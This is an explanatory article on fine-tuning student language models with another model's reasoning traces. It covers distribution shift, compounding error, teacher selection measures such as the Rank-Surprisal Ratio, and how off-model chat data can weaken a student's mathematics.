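# Fine-tuning a model on reasoning written by a different model: distribution shift and its effects

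## What changes when a model learns from another model's reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far, then draws one token and adds it to the text. Researchers call the rule that turns the text so far into next-token probabilities the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

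Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and on a hard mathematics problem it can run to thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and false starts. Developers can train a model to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for right answers, but this takes a lot of compute. A method that takes less compute, a form of distillation, is to collect traces from a model that already reasons well (the teacher) and train a second model (the student) to imitate them.

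Along with a solution, a reasoning trace contains the teacher's phrasing, layout, step size and habits of checking its work. A student that imitates the trace learns all of these.

### The training loss

The usual method of imitation is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It takes a fixed set of example texts and adjusts the student's weights (the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour) so that the student gives each token of each example a higher probability. Write Q for the student's policy, yₜ for the t-th token of a trace, and cₜ for everything that comes before it: the problem, plus the first t − 1 tokens. The loss, which training pushes down, is

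L = − E [ log Q(y₁ | c₁) + log Q(y₂ | c₂) + … + log Q(yₙ | cₙ) ]

where E is the average over the training traces. The sum inside the brackets is just log Q(y), the log of the probability that the student would write the whole trace y.

Now suppose that all the traces come from a teacher with policy P. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is

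KL(P ‖ Q) = E [ log P(y) ] − E [ log Q(y) ]

with both averages over traces that the teacher writes. The first term depends on the teacher alone, so no change to the student's weights can move it. The second term, minus sign included, is the SFT loss. Pushing down one therefore pushes down the other. Because the average runs over the teacher's text, this is the forward KL; the reverse KL averages over the student's text instead. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, make the same identification. There is one wrinkle. Developers often keep only the traces that end in a right answer, and P is then the teacher's policy after that filter.

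Forward KL penalizes the student heavily if the teacher sometimes writes a token to which the student gives almost no probability, because log Q is then hugely negative. So the student has to spread its probability over everything the teacher writes. A small student may manage this only by also giving probability to tokens that the teacher would rarely write, which Agarwal and colleagues warn can lead to hallucination and poor text.

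The loss counts trace tokens and answer tokens in the same way. It does not require the trace to be faithful, that is, to reflect what actually produced the answer.

### Two shifts

People who talk about distribution shift in distillation often run two different things together.

Before training starts, the teacher's text already differs from anything the student would write, and the student's weights must change to close the gap. How much they must change depends on how improbable the text is under the student model. In a language model's output layer, the loss pushes up the target token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, so the push is almost zero for a token at 99% and close to its maximum for a token at 1%.

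Researchers measure this distance in a few ways, including surprisal and rank. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives it, so the SFT loss is the total surprisal of a trace. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, define the rank of a token as one plus the number of tokens to which the student gives a higher probability, so the most probable token has rank 1. They stress that surprisal and rank can give conflicting results.

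Two tokens can have the same surprisal but different ranks. As an invented example, suppose the student has written "x =" and gives 97% probability to "4", 1% to "5", and less than 1% to every other token. If the teacher's trace has "5", that token's surprisal is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and its rank is 2. At the start of a new sentence, where dozens of openings are reasonable, the teacher's token might also have a probability of 1%, but with 29 other tokens more likely. Its surprisal is still 4.6, but its rank is 30.

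Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal of a text, which gives a more intuitive number. Suppose the student assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. Their surprisals are 0.11, 0.69, 0.69 and 4.61, so the average is 1.52 and the perplexity is about 4.6. This means that, on average, the student is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four or five tokens. Without the last token, the perplexity would be about 1.6, which shows that a few improbable tokens can dominate the figure for a whole trace.

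Real traces have lower averages because most tokens in a piece of mathematics are easy to predict. With Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, as the student, Yang and colleagues measured an average surprisal of 0.55 (a perplexity of about 1.7) on traces from Mistral's Magistral-Small and 1.36 (about 3.9) on traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The loss at the start of training gives the same information without a separate measurement. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that solutions from a stronger model began with a lower loss than human-written solutions to the same kind of problem, and took this to mean that the model-written text was closer to the student's own distribution.

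The second shift appears only when the trained student is used. During SFT, every prediction the student makes follows a prefix that the teacher wrote. In use, the student continues its own prefixes, including any errors in them. Agarwal and colleagues describe the effect as a cascade, since an early error changes the context for every later prediction. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, add that errors are especially harmful in mathematics because each step depends on the ones before it, and a student that has seen only correct demonstrations has no reliable way to recover from a wrong step.

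Either shift can occur without the other. If the student writes the text and the teacher only grades each token, the prefixes match those the student produces when generating, but the teacher may still assign high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the student. Conversely, a trace may have low surprisal throughout, so that the weights need to change very little, yet be long enough for small deviations during generation to lead the student to unfamiliar prefixes. More passes over the same traces will reduce their surprisal but may not improve the student's predictions after prefixes that no teacher wrote.

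### How errors compound

The second shift is an old problem in imitation learning, where a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Suppose a self-driving car learns from recordings of a good driver, which show the car in the middle of the lane. If it steers slightly wrong, it ends up near the edge of the road, where it has no examples to follow, and so it makes another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that under plain imitation the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task lasts T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the learner departs from the expert with probability ε at each step while it remains in situations the expert would have reached. A first error at step t may spoil the remaining T − t steps. Multiplying T − t by ε and summing over every t gives about εT²/2,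 and the formal bound is εT².

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that mistakes can compound severely in some problems. It cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. For an error rate of 0.1% and a sequence length of 5,000, the formula gives about 2,250 mistakes, whereas independent errors at the same rate would give five.

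The same paper proposes a remedy called DAgger, an algorithm that runs the learner, records what the expert would have done in each state the learner reached, adds those answers to the training data, retrains, and repeats. If the learner's error rate on its own states is ε, the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong move can add to the cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. Otherwise, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. In a reasoning trace, u is small for an arithmetic slip that the teacher would catch two lines later, but large for a misreading of the problem that can only be fixed by starting again.

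Suppose that at each token the student has a 0.1% chance of writing something that takes it outside the contexts its training covered. Over a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens, which is a realistic length, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. Over a 100-token answer, it is below 10%. The rate per token would have to fall to roughly 0.014% to reduce the chance for the long trace to 50%.

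This calculation crudely assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of leading the student into unfamiliar context. Even if that happens, the student may still solve the problem, either by handling the unfamiliar context well or by returning to a familiar one.

SFT on long traces can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. The older analysis behind that bound counts the steps at which learner and expert disagree, but SFT uses the logarithmic loss, which fits the distribution of whole sequences. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that with this loss, the number of demonstrations a learner needs does not have to grow with length. The main conditions are that the total reward lies on a fixed scale, that the complexity of the learner's set of possible policies does not grow with length, and that this set includes the expert's policy.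 A mathematics problem with one mark for the final answer meets the first condition. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall from the expert did not grow with task length. Small text-generation tests gave mostly similar results, though less clearly.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when the learner cannot represent the expert, and they give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. Even if the best available student is close to the teacher, as measured by squared Hellinger distance over whole sequences, next-token training may produce a student whose distance from the teacher is larger than the best student's by a factor proportional to the length of the text. They also proved that no objective that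 sums token-by-token losses, including the objectives of interactive methods, can avoid this growth in general.

So the quadratic bound is a worst case, and much depends on how well the student could copy its teacher even with unlimited data. A student with a few billion parameters presumably could not copy a teacher with several hundred billion very well.

### Off-policy and off-model text

Text is on-policy if the current student samples it, and off-policy otherwise. Off-model text is written by a different model, so it is always off-policy, but not all off-policy text is off-model. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, demonstrates why this distinction matters.

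The experimenters instructed each student, in its system prompt, to talk like a pirate, collected its answers, and then fine-tuned the same student on them under a normal prompt. A student with a normal prompt hardly ever talks like a pirate, so this text was off-policy, but it was not off-model because the student's own weights had produced it. The students lost little or no performance, except on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that directly penalises such a style. When the experimenters instead used another model's ordinary chat answers, some students became much worse at mathematics. The damage therefore cannot come only from the text differing from what the student would have written under a normal prompt.

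### The DeepSeek-R1 distillation

DeepSeek's success with SFT on another model's reasoning made the method popular. In January 2025 the Chinese company published R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) also describes a set of 804,745 training samples that the company assembled. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with traces from an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek kept only correct responses and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The remaining 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Samples averaged 5,355 tokens overall and 6,094 in mathematics.

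They then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this set, using SFT alone with no reinforcement learning afterwards. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the smallest student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 28.9% of problems, while GPT-4o, then a leading general model, solved 9.3%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%, and the two Llama students solved 50.4% and 70.0%.

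A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning in place of training on the teacher's traces. At this size, training on the traces gave a score about 25 points higher and took a fraction of the compute.

Compounding error did not ruin these students, even though their traces were as long as the one in the arithmetic above and most of the students were much smaller than their teacher. One possible explanation is that R1's traces often contain flawed prefixes followed by corrections. Training on them gives a student at least some practice in recovering from errors, although the errors are the teacher's and not its own. This is a conjecture, but it fits the role that u plays in the theory.

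Much the same recipe fails elsewhere, and it is harder to explain why. In the May 2026 experiments, Qwen students lost mathematical ability after SFT on chat answers from two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Yang and colleagues paired eleven teachers with five students and found that neither a teacher's size nor its own test score reliably predicted how good a student it would produce. DeepSeek's students trained on hundreds of thousands of long traces, which covered the same kinds of problems as the tests, and they probably had little long-form reasoning of their own to lose. Any of these advantages might explain their success, but all six students had the same training data, so we can't tell from DeepSeek's results which advantages mattered.

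## Eleven teachers and five students: whose reasoning helps whom

DeepSeek's students all had the same teacher, but Yang and colleagues paired five students with eleven teachers, and their results show how much the choice of teacher matters. The teachers ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and several Qwen models, among them QwQ-32B. The students were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants.

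Each teacher generated three sets of traces for the same 5,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers trained each student separately on each set, and the published scores average the three runs for each teacher-student pair. A score is the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four attempts at each problem and over four tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the easier AMC 2023, and MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The researchers left traces with wrong answers in the training data. These made up 14% to 22% of the traces they could check, depending on the teacher.

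### One student's results

The results for Qwen-2.5-7B give a good idea of the whole. The rank column caps each token's rank at 100.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Tokens per trace | Average surprisal | Average rank | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 9,070 | 0.82 | 2.28 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 10,474 | 0.65 | 1.87 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 13,146 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 51.8 |
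| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 10,887 | 0.77 | 2.26 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 8,798 | 0.60 | 1.84 | 48.3 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 10,993 | 0.55 | 1.71 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 12,078 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 12,571 | 0.80 | 2.42 | 45.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 3,823 | 1.36 | 5.19 | 42.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 2,552 | 1.24 | 4.56 | 40.7 |
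| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 3,643 | 1.13 | 3.92 | 35.2 |

Every row uses the same problems, but the student scores almost 17 points higher with the best teacher than with the worst. DeepSeek-R1 is about twenty times the size of QwQ-32B and scores six points higher on the tests, but a student trained on its traces scores nearly five points lower than one trained on QwQ-32B's. A student trained on traces from a 4-billion-parameter teacher scores almost as high as the best.

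The teachers rank somewhat differently for other students. LLaMA-3.1-8B reaches 28.1 on DeepSeek-R1's traces, within a tenth of a point of its best result, whereas R1 comes seventh for Qwen-2.5-7B. But Phi-4 is the worst teacher for all five students, and the two GPT-OSS models are the next worst for four of them.

### Why familiar text is not enough

It would be natural to guess that a student learns best from the traces it finds least surprising. The guess does poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B the least surprising teacher is Magistral-Small, which comes sixth. Across the five students, average surprisal has a Spearman correlation of only 0.49 with the results. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they match exactly, 0 when they have nothing to do with each other, and the figures here ignore its sign.)

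Part of the reason is that tokens to which the student already assigns high probability hardly change its weights, so it learns little from a trace it could nearly have written itself. Very surprising traces also do badly, as the GPT-OSS rows show. Moderately surprising traces come from both good and bad teachers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same average surprisal for this student, 0.820 and 0.825, but very different results.

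They do differ in rank, with QwQ's tokens sitting higher in the student's list of candidates (an average rank of 2.28 against 2.48). Yang and colleagues propose that the useful tokens are improbable in absolute terms but still near the top of the student's list. For example, a student might usually go straight from a result to the next step, but perhaps one time in twelve substitute the result back into the equation. A teacher that always checks this way surprises the student, but training only has to make an existing habit more common. If the teacher opens its check with an abbreviation that the student has hardly ever seen, training has no such habit to build on.

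The researchers illustrated the idea with a small simulation. They gave an artificial student one dominant and one minority pattern of tokens, then drew text from each and from a third, foreign pattern. Text from the minority pattern had nearly twice the surprisal of text from the dominant one (2.73 against 1.38), but its average rank was only 4.31, against 2.49 for the dominant pattern. Foreign text had an average rank of 11.57. The simulation doesn't test the idea, because the researchers decided in advance that the minority pattern would stand for good teaching.

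### The Rank-Surprisal Ratio

Let rₖ be the rank of the k-th token in a trace and sₖ its surprisal. A token that is improbable but highly ranked has a small rₖ and a large sₖ, so the ratio rₖ/sₖ is low. The obvious score for a whole trace is the average of these ratios.

The obvious score, the average ratio of a token's rank to its surprisal, fails badly because the ratio becomes huge when the student is almost certain of a token. Such a token has rank 1 and a surprisal close to zero, so at a probability of 99.9999% the ratio is about a million. Mathematical text is full of these tokens, and for Qwen-2.5-7B the averages were between 5 million and 55 million. Ranking the eleven teachers by these averages put GPT-OSS-20B first.

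The remedy is to weight each token's ratio by its surprisal, so that tokens with nothing to teach count for almost nothing. The surprisals then cancel:

[ s₁(r₁/s₁) + … + sₙ(rₙ/sₙ) ] / (s₁ + … + sₙ) = (r₁ + … + rₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ)

The Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR) is the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the surprisals, and lower is better. The researchers cap each rank at 100 because a student's vocabulary is huge, and a token ranked 5,000th is no more familiar to the student than one ranked 50,000th.

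If three tokens have surprisals of 0.1, 2.3 and 1.1 and ranks of 1, 3 and 2, the ranks add up to 6 and the surprisals to 3.5, so the ratio is 1.71. The second token has a probability of only 10%, but it is the student's third choice. If a token with a surprisal of 6.0 and a rank of 40 replaces it, the sums become 43 and 7.2, and the ratio rises to 5.97. The higher surprisal alone would lower the ratio, but the rank increases by a much larger factor.

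With the same three tokens, the weighting keeps the easiest one from dominating the result. Their separate ratios are 10, 1.30 and 1.82, which average 4.37, mostly because of the easiest token. If that token's surprisal fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the plain average would rise to 334, while the RSR would rise only from 1.71 to 1.76.

The difference is easy to see in real traces. GPT-OSS-20B writes in clipped notes such as "Check no extra trick: cross product magnitude?", where the word "trick" ranked 1,414th among the predictions of the student, Qwen-2.5-7B. The nine tokens of that line have an RSR of about 7.5. Nemotron-Super wrote an ordinary full sentence about what a problem does not mention, and nearly every token was the student's top prediction. Its ratios are also high, but because its tokens are so predictable. QwQ-32B is less predictable to the student than Nemotron-Super and more predictable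 than GPT-OSS-20B, and over whole datasets it has the lowest RSR of any teacher for this student, 2.78.

### How well the ratio predicts

Averaged over the five students, RSR has a correlation of 0.86 with the trained student's score. The correlation is 0.01 for the teacher's size, 0.23 for the teacher's own test score, and 0.59 for average rank without surprisal. The best alternative, at 0.65, is a crude rule that rewards long traces and counts words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". Estimating RSR from 200 traces per teacher works as well as using all 5,000.

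This figure is impressive, but there are reasons to discount it a little. Three of the teachers (the two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4) write traces less than half as long as anyone else's, and they nearly always come last, so any measure that picks them out will look good. Recomputing the correlations from the published averages without these three lowers RSR's to between 0.61 and 0.81, depending on the student. Surprisal's correlation falls much further. For Qwen-2.5-7B it drops from 0.55 to about 0.1, while RSR's drops from 0.92 to 0.80, so RSR does contain something that surprisal lacks. But RSR wrongly rates Phi-4 above both GPT-OSS models for every student.

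The correlation also depends on the details of the formula. Capping ranks at 50 instead of 100 cuts it to 0.70, and the researchers chose parts of the design by checking which options correlated better on these same pairs. The correlation was still 0.79 when they computed every ratio with Qwen-3-14B, regardless of which student was to be trained, so much of what RSR measures is how useful a trace is for training students in general.

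In one test of RSR as a way to choose teachers, the researchers took six candidates, deliberately leaving out the most reliable ones, and looked at 200 traces from each. The two teachers that RSR ranked highest for each student led to an average score of 48.3. Choosing teachers with perfect foresight would have given 48.7, and the other selection methods between 45.6 and 47.2.

In another test, they chose one trace for each problem from a pool of 33. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 53.2 after training on the traces with the lowest RSR and 45.7 after training on randomly chosen ones, and the other four students gained 6 to 8 points. Most of the gain seems to come from finding a good teacher. QwQ-32B wrote 56% of the traces selected for Qwen-2.5-7B, and training on QwQ-32B's traces alone gives 52.0. When the pool had only seven teachers, the same student scored 50.0 with selected traces, two points below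 its score when trained only on traces from Qwen-3-8B, one of the seven.

A large unselected training set can also work better than a small selected one. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 28.5 after training on 5,000 selected traces and 41.5 after training on an unselected set of 55,000, made up of one trace per problem from each teacher. Qwen-3-14B did better with the selected traces, scoring 78.6, compared with 72.7 with the larger set. Yang and colleagues suggest that the LLaMA model had seen little reasoning before and needed more of it.

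All the traces came from mathematics problems, and all the students were base models. The one test outside mathematics was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, on which students trained on traces selected by RSR averaged 40.4, against 35.3 for random selection. The evidence does not establish that a low ratio itself makes a trace useful, because traces with low ratios also come from particular teachers, with particular ways of setting out a solution. Separating these explanations would require rewriting traces to change the ratio without changing the reasoning.

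### Selection by likelihood

Before RSR, the best-known way to fit data to a student was to pick responses to which the student already assigned high probability. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduced GRAPE, a method that gathers answers to each question from several models and keeps the one most probable under the student. The idea is that a student's pretraining contains far more than any fine-tuning set could replace, so fine-tuning should disturb it as little as possible.

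In the GRAPE paper's tests on coding, mathematics and logic problems with short step-by-step solutions, students trained on the selected answers scored up to 13.8 points higher than students trained on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest available model. Mistral-7B averaged 36.3 when trained on the selected answers, and 32.7 when trained on either the large model's answers or three times as much unselected data.

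The same rule helps little on long reasoning traces. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on the least surprising of the 33 traces for each problem, it scored 46.4, less than a point higher than with randomly chosen traces.

*LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same pool of traces with three students, two of them new, and reported less favorable results. It counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts is right, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Picking the most probable trace did worse than random choice for all three students, and the gap was large for Llama-3.2-3B (13.2 against 21.0). Picking by RSR beat random choice by 2.4 points on Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.6 on Llama-3.2-3B, but did slightly worse on Qwen-2.5-1.5B. These results suggest that RSR helps modestly and is unreliable for very small students.

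Their own method, LARK, estimates how quickly the loss on a trace would fall during training. It scored higher than RSR in every case, for example 58.0 against 50.9 on Qwen-2.5-7B. In the traces LARK selected, the student gave the teacher's tokens an average probability of 0.28, compared with 0.45 across the whole pool, and its remaining probability was concentrated on a few alternatives. RSR selects for a similar pattern, but the argument behind it is different.

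When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on each teacher separately and tested it on AMC problems, the GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 were among the best teachers. Their students scored above 65%, while those of Magistral and Nemotron scored below 55%. This nearly reverses the ranking in the table above. One of the two scoring rules counts any success in five attempts, which favours a student whose attempts vary. That may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Until someone applies both rules to the same trained students, the low ranking of the GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 deserves less confidence than 55 pairings would otherwise justify.

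Likelihood may work for GRAPE because its candidates are short solutions from conventional chat models, which contain little routine filler. A long trace can have a high average probability because it restates the problem and rechecks simple sums. This explanation is a guess, but other work also suggests that no single measure of difficulty suits every student. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight students on mathematics and commonsense questions with fairly short reasoning. Measures based on perplexity predicted results for weak students such as Gemma-2B, but not consistently for the rest. The researchers then searched for a formula that combined data quality, difficulty and the student's ability. The best one they found had an average correlation of 0.61 with the results, compared with 0.56 for a score of data quality alone.

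### A coding model that got worse

In the pairings above, a poor choice of teacher only reduces the benefit, but it can make an already competent student worse. Motif Technologies' *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a report on a 12.7-billion-parameter model, gives an example from the company's early experiments. Before the company added any synthetic traces, its model solved 51.78% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v5 at the first attempt. The figure rose to 63.69% with traces from Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, but fell to 33.92% with traces from GPT-OSS-120B.

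Two capable teachers left the student almost 30 points apart, one above its starting score and the other below it. Motif Technologies hypothesizes that GPT-OSS breaks problems into steps whose size and complexity do not match the student's own reasoning, but it offers no measurement to support this. The high ranks of GPT-OSS tokens in the mathematics study are consistent with the hypothesis, and GPT-OSS traces have also harmed Qwen3-8B, another student that could already reason. But Motif's results are single figures from its own development work, and a formatting problem could also produce such a drop.

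### Small students and long traces

Researchers had noticed before 2026 that the strongest model is not always the best teacher, and at first they attributed this to the student's size. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. Each student learned either from long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview or from short ones by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size and family.

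Students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with the short traces, and larger students did better with the long ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 34.2 with short traces and 27.0 with long ones, while Qwen2.5-32B averaged 59.3 with short and 73.0 with long. Li and colleagues called this the small model learnability gap. They found a similar but weaker pattern for teacher size. The smallest students learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student did almost equally well with either.

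Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one long trace to every four short ones, compared with 40.3 on long traces alone and 43.4 on short traces alone. The tokens that moved furthest in the student's ranking after training on long traces were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in *MI-Distillation*, with short traces better for Qwen2.5 students of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and long ones marginally better at 7 billion. They then averaged the weights of QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in different proportions to make a series of teachers ranging from long-winded to concise. Students of 3 billion parameters usually learned most from a teacher somewhere in between.

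But trace length cannot fully explain the results. In the 2026 pairings, Qwen-2.5-3B, a small student, learned best from teachers that wrote about 10,000 tokens per trace and worst from the three that wrote under 4,000. Instruction training doesn't explain the conflict with Li and colleagues, who mainly used instruction-trained students but found a wider gap in base models. The source of the short traces is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues took theirs from a conventional chat model in the student's own family, while the short traces of 2026 came from reasoning models with an unfamiliar shorthand. A short trace can be harder to imitate than a long one if it leaves out the steps that would make the next token predictable.

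### Corrections that the student can reproduce

All these methods choose among finished traces, but the student can also guide selection while the teacher is still writing. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the teacher proposes several versions of each chunk of a trace, and the method uses the student's probabilities to choose which ones to keep. The student first trains on a few of the teacher's traces to make its probabilities meaningful for this choice. For each problem, the trace with the lowest perplexity goes into the training set.

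Zhu and colleagues have the student attempt each problem five times. They sort the problems it gets wrong into three groups: those where it repeats one wrong answer, those where it gives a different wrong answer each time, and those where it fails only occasionally. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, receives one of the failed attempts and writes five corrections, with instructions that depend on the kind of failure. Where possible, the teacher keeps the student's work up to the first error and continues from there.

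The method considers only corrections that reach the right answer, and keeps the one whose first eight sentences after the error are most probable under the student model. It ignores later sentences because they are easy to predict in every candidate once the solution is correct again, so including them would make the candidates harder to distinguish.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the student, this gave an average of 79.0 over five sets of mathematics problems. Picking a correct candidate at random gave 76.6, scoring the whole correction gave 77.3, and using ordinary solutions that the teacher wrote without seeing the student's attempt gave 75.9. On MATH, the hardest of the five sets, an earlier error-correction method called LEMMA scored 48.8, while Zhu and colleagues' method scored 46.2 even after they enlarged their training set to the size of LEMMA's.

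This method selects by likelihood, which helped little with long traces. It probably works here because every candidate already departs from the student's reasoning exactly where the student went wrong. The trace is bound to contain something new, so the score only has to measure whether the student can follow it, whereas RSR has to measure both. Consistent with this, how the teacher wrote the corrections mattered more than which one was selected. When the researchers replaced the three sets of instructions with a single request for a minimal correction, the average fell from 79.0 to 72.9.

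## Ordinary chat answers from another model that weaken mathematical reasoning

Training on text with almost no mathematics, such as the answers to everyday chat requests in the LessWrong study of May 2026, can also weaken a student model's mathematical ability.

The requests came from Alpaca, a public collection of general prompts. For each pairing, the teacher answered them and the experimenters fine-tuned the student on the answers, mostly with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The teachers ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The students included Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with its thinking mode off. Unlike the base models in Yang and colleagues' pairings, these students had already been trained as assistants and could work through hard problems, so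 fine-tuning could weaken that ability.

The experimenters then tested each student on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, which were IFEval (instruction-following), MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge), MATH-500, and a set of Olympiad problems. Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up. On the two mathematics tests, the results ranged from almost no change to a large drop, depending on both the student and the teacher. With 200 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the smaller drops may be noise.

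An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas an Olympiad problem generally needs a long chain of steps, so the experimenters suspected that the training harms long reasoning in particular. Scores within MATH-500 fell further on the harder problems, which is consistent with that explanation but also with many other kinds of damage, because the student was already close to getting those problems wrong.

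Alpaca includes some simple mathematics problems, and bad answers to them might have taught the students bad habits. But removing those problems and training the students again made no difference.

### Weak teachers, surprising text and noisy weights

The students may have become worse at math partly by imitating a model that is poor at it. An answer about gift ideas contains no algebra, but it may still indicate roughly how capable the model that wrote it is, and a student that matches that general level will fit the text better. This can't fully explain the harm, because training on answers from two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also harmed the Qwen students.

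The experimenters also fitted a line relating the damage to the gap between the teacher's and the student's scores, though I would not rely on it. The line predicted substantial damage when there was no gap, and zero damage only at a gap of 0.13, which presumably means a teacher scoring 13 points higher than its student.

Most of the correlation comes from the Llama models, which are bad at mathematics and whose answers tend to harm other students. Without them, it drops to 0.39. A weak teacher may well make the harm worse, but students can still get worse at mathematics when the teacher is strong.

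The damage correlated only weakly with the perplexity of the teacher's answers under the student, even though fitting improbable text forces larger changes to the weights. The experimenters also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama-8B, a task borrowed from research on whether such lists can pass on a teacher's traits. The lists had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

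The number lists are a weaker test than they look. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and an arbitrary digit has a surprisal of about ln 10, or 2.3, however well the student has learned the task. If the student already spreads its probability over the ten digits, training doesn't push it in a consistent direction. By contrast, when the teacher uses an unfamiliar phrase in every answer, every example pushes the weights the same way.

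*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) also provides direct evidence that surprising tokens matter. De la Fuente and Conmy used LoRA to train Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers that Claude Opus had written from a particular philosophical viewpoint, and its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 70% to 48%. The score fell only to 63% when they left out of the loss the 5% of tokens with the highest surprisal under the model before fine-tuning. Leaving out these tokens helped less when they trained all the weights, raising the score from 50.5% to 56.6%.

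If 5% of the tokens can cause that much of the damage, a text's average perplexity is too coarse to detect it. Other work on small students also attributes harm to improbable tokens. So the LessWrong results are evidence against average perplexity as a predictor, but they don't rule out improbable tokens as a cause, and those tokens may be the ones that carry the teacher's style.

The experimenters' third hypothesis was that fitting another model's text might change the weights more or less at random, leaving the student a little worse at everything. To test this, they trained a student on an even mix of its own answers, labelled mode A, and the teacher's answers, labelled mode B. They then gave it mathematics problems with one of the two labels in the system prompt. The student did as well as before training in mode A, but its scores fell in mode B.

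This is the clearest result in the study. Both modes use the same weights, so the student still had the ability it failed to use in mode B, and random noise would have harmed both modes. With full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, the two Qwen students tested still declined only in mode B, but Llama-70B declined in both. The experimenters suggest that answers from the 8B and 70B Llama models are hard to tell apart, though they admit this doesn't explain why the similarity mattered only with full fine-tuning.

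### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers' preferred explanation is that the student takes on the teacher's reasoning style and reasons badly in it. Qwen models, for example, write mathematics in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and often use similar formatting in casual chat. Llama-8B rarely uses such formatting in its chat answers, and Qwen models stop using it after training on those answers. Reinforcement learning had made the Qwen models good at solving problems in their own style, but had given them no practice in Llama's.

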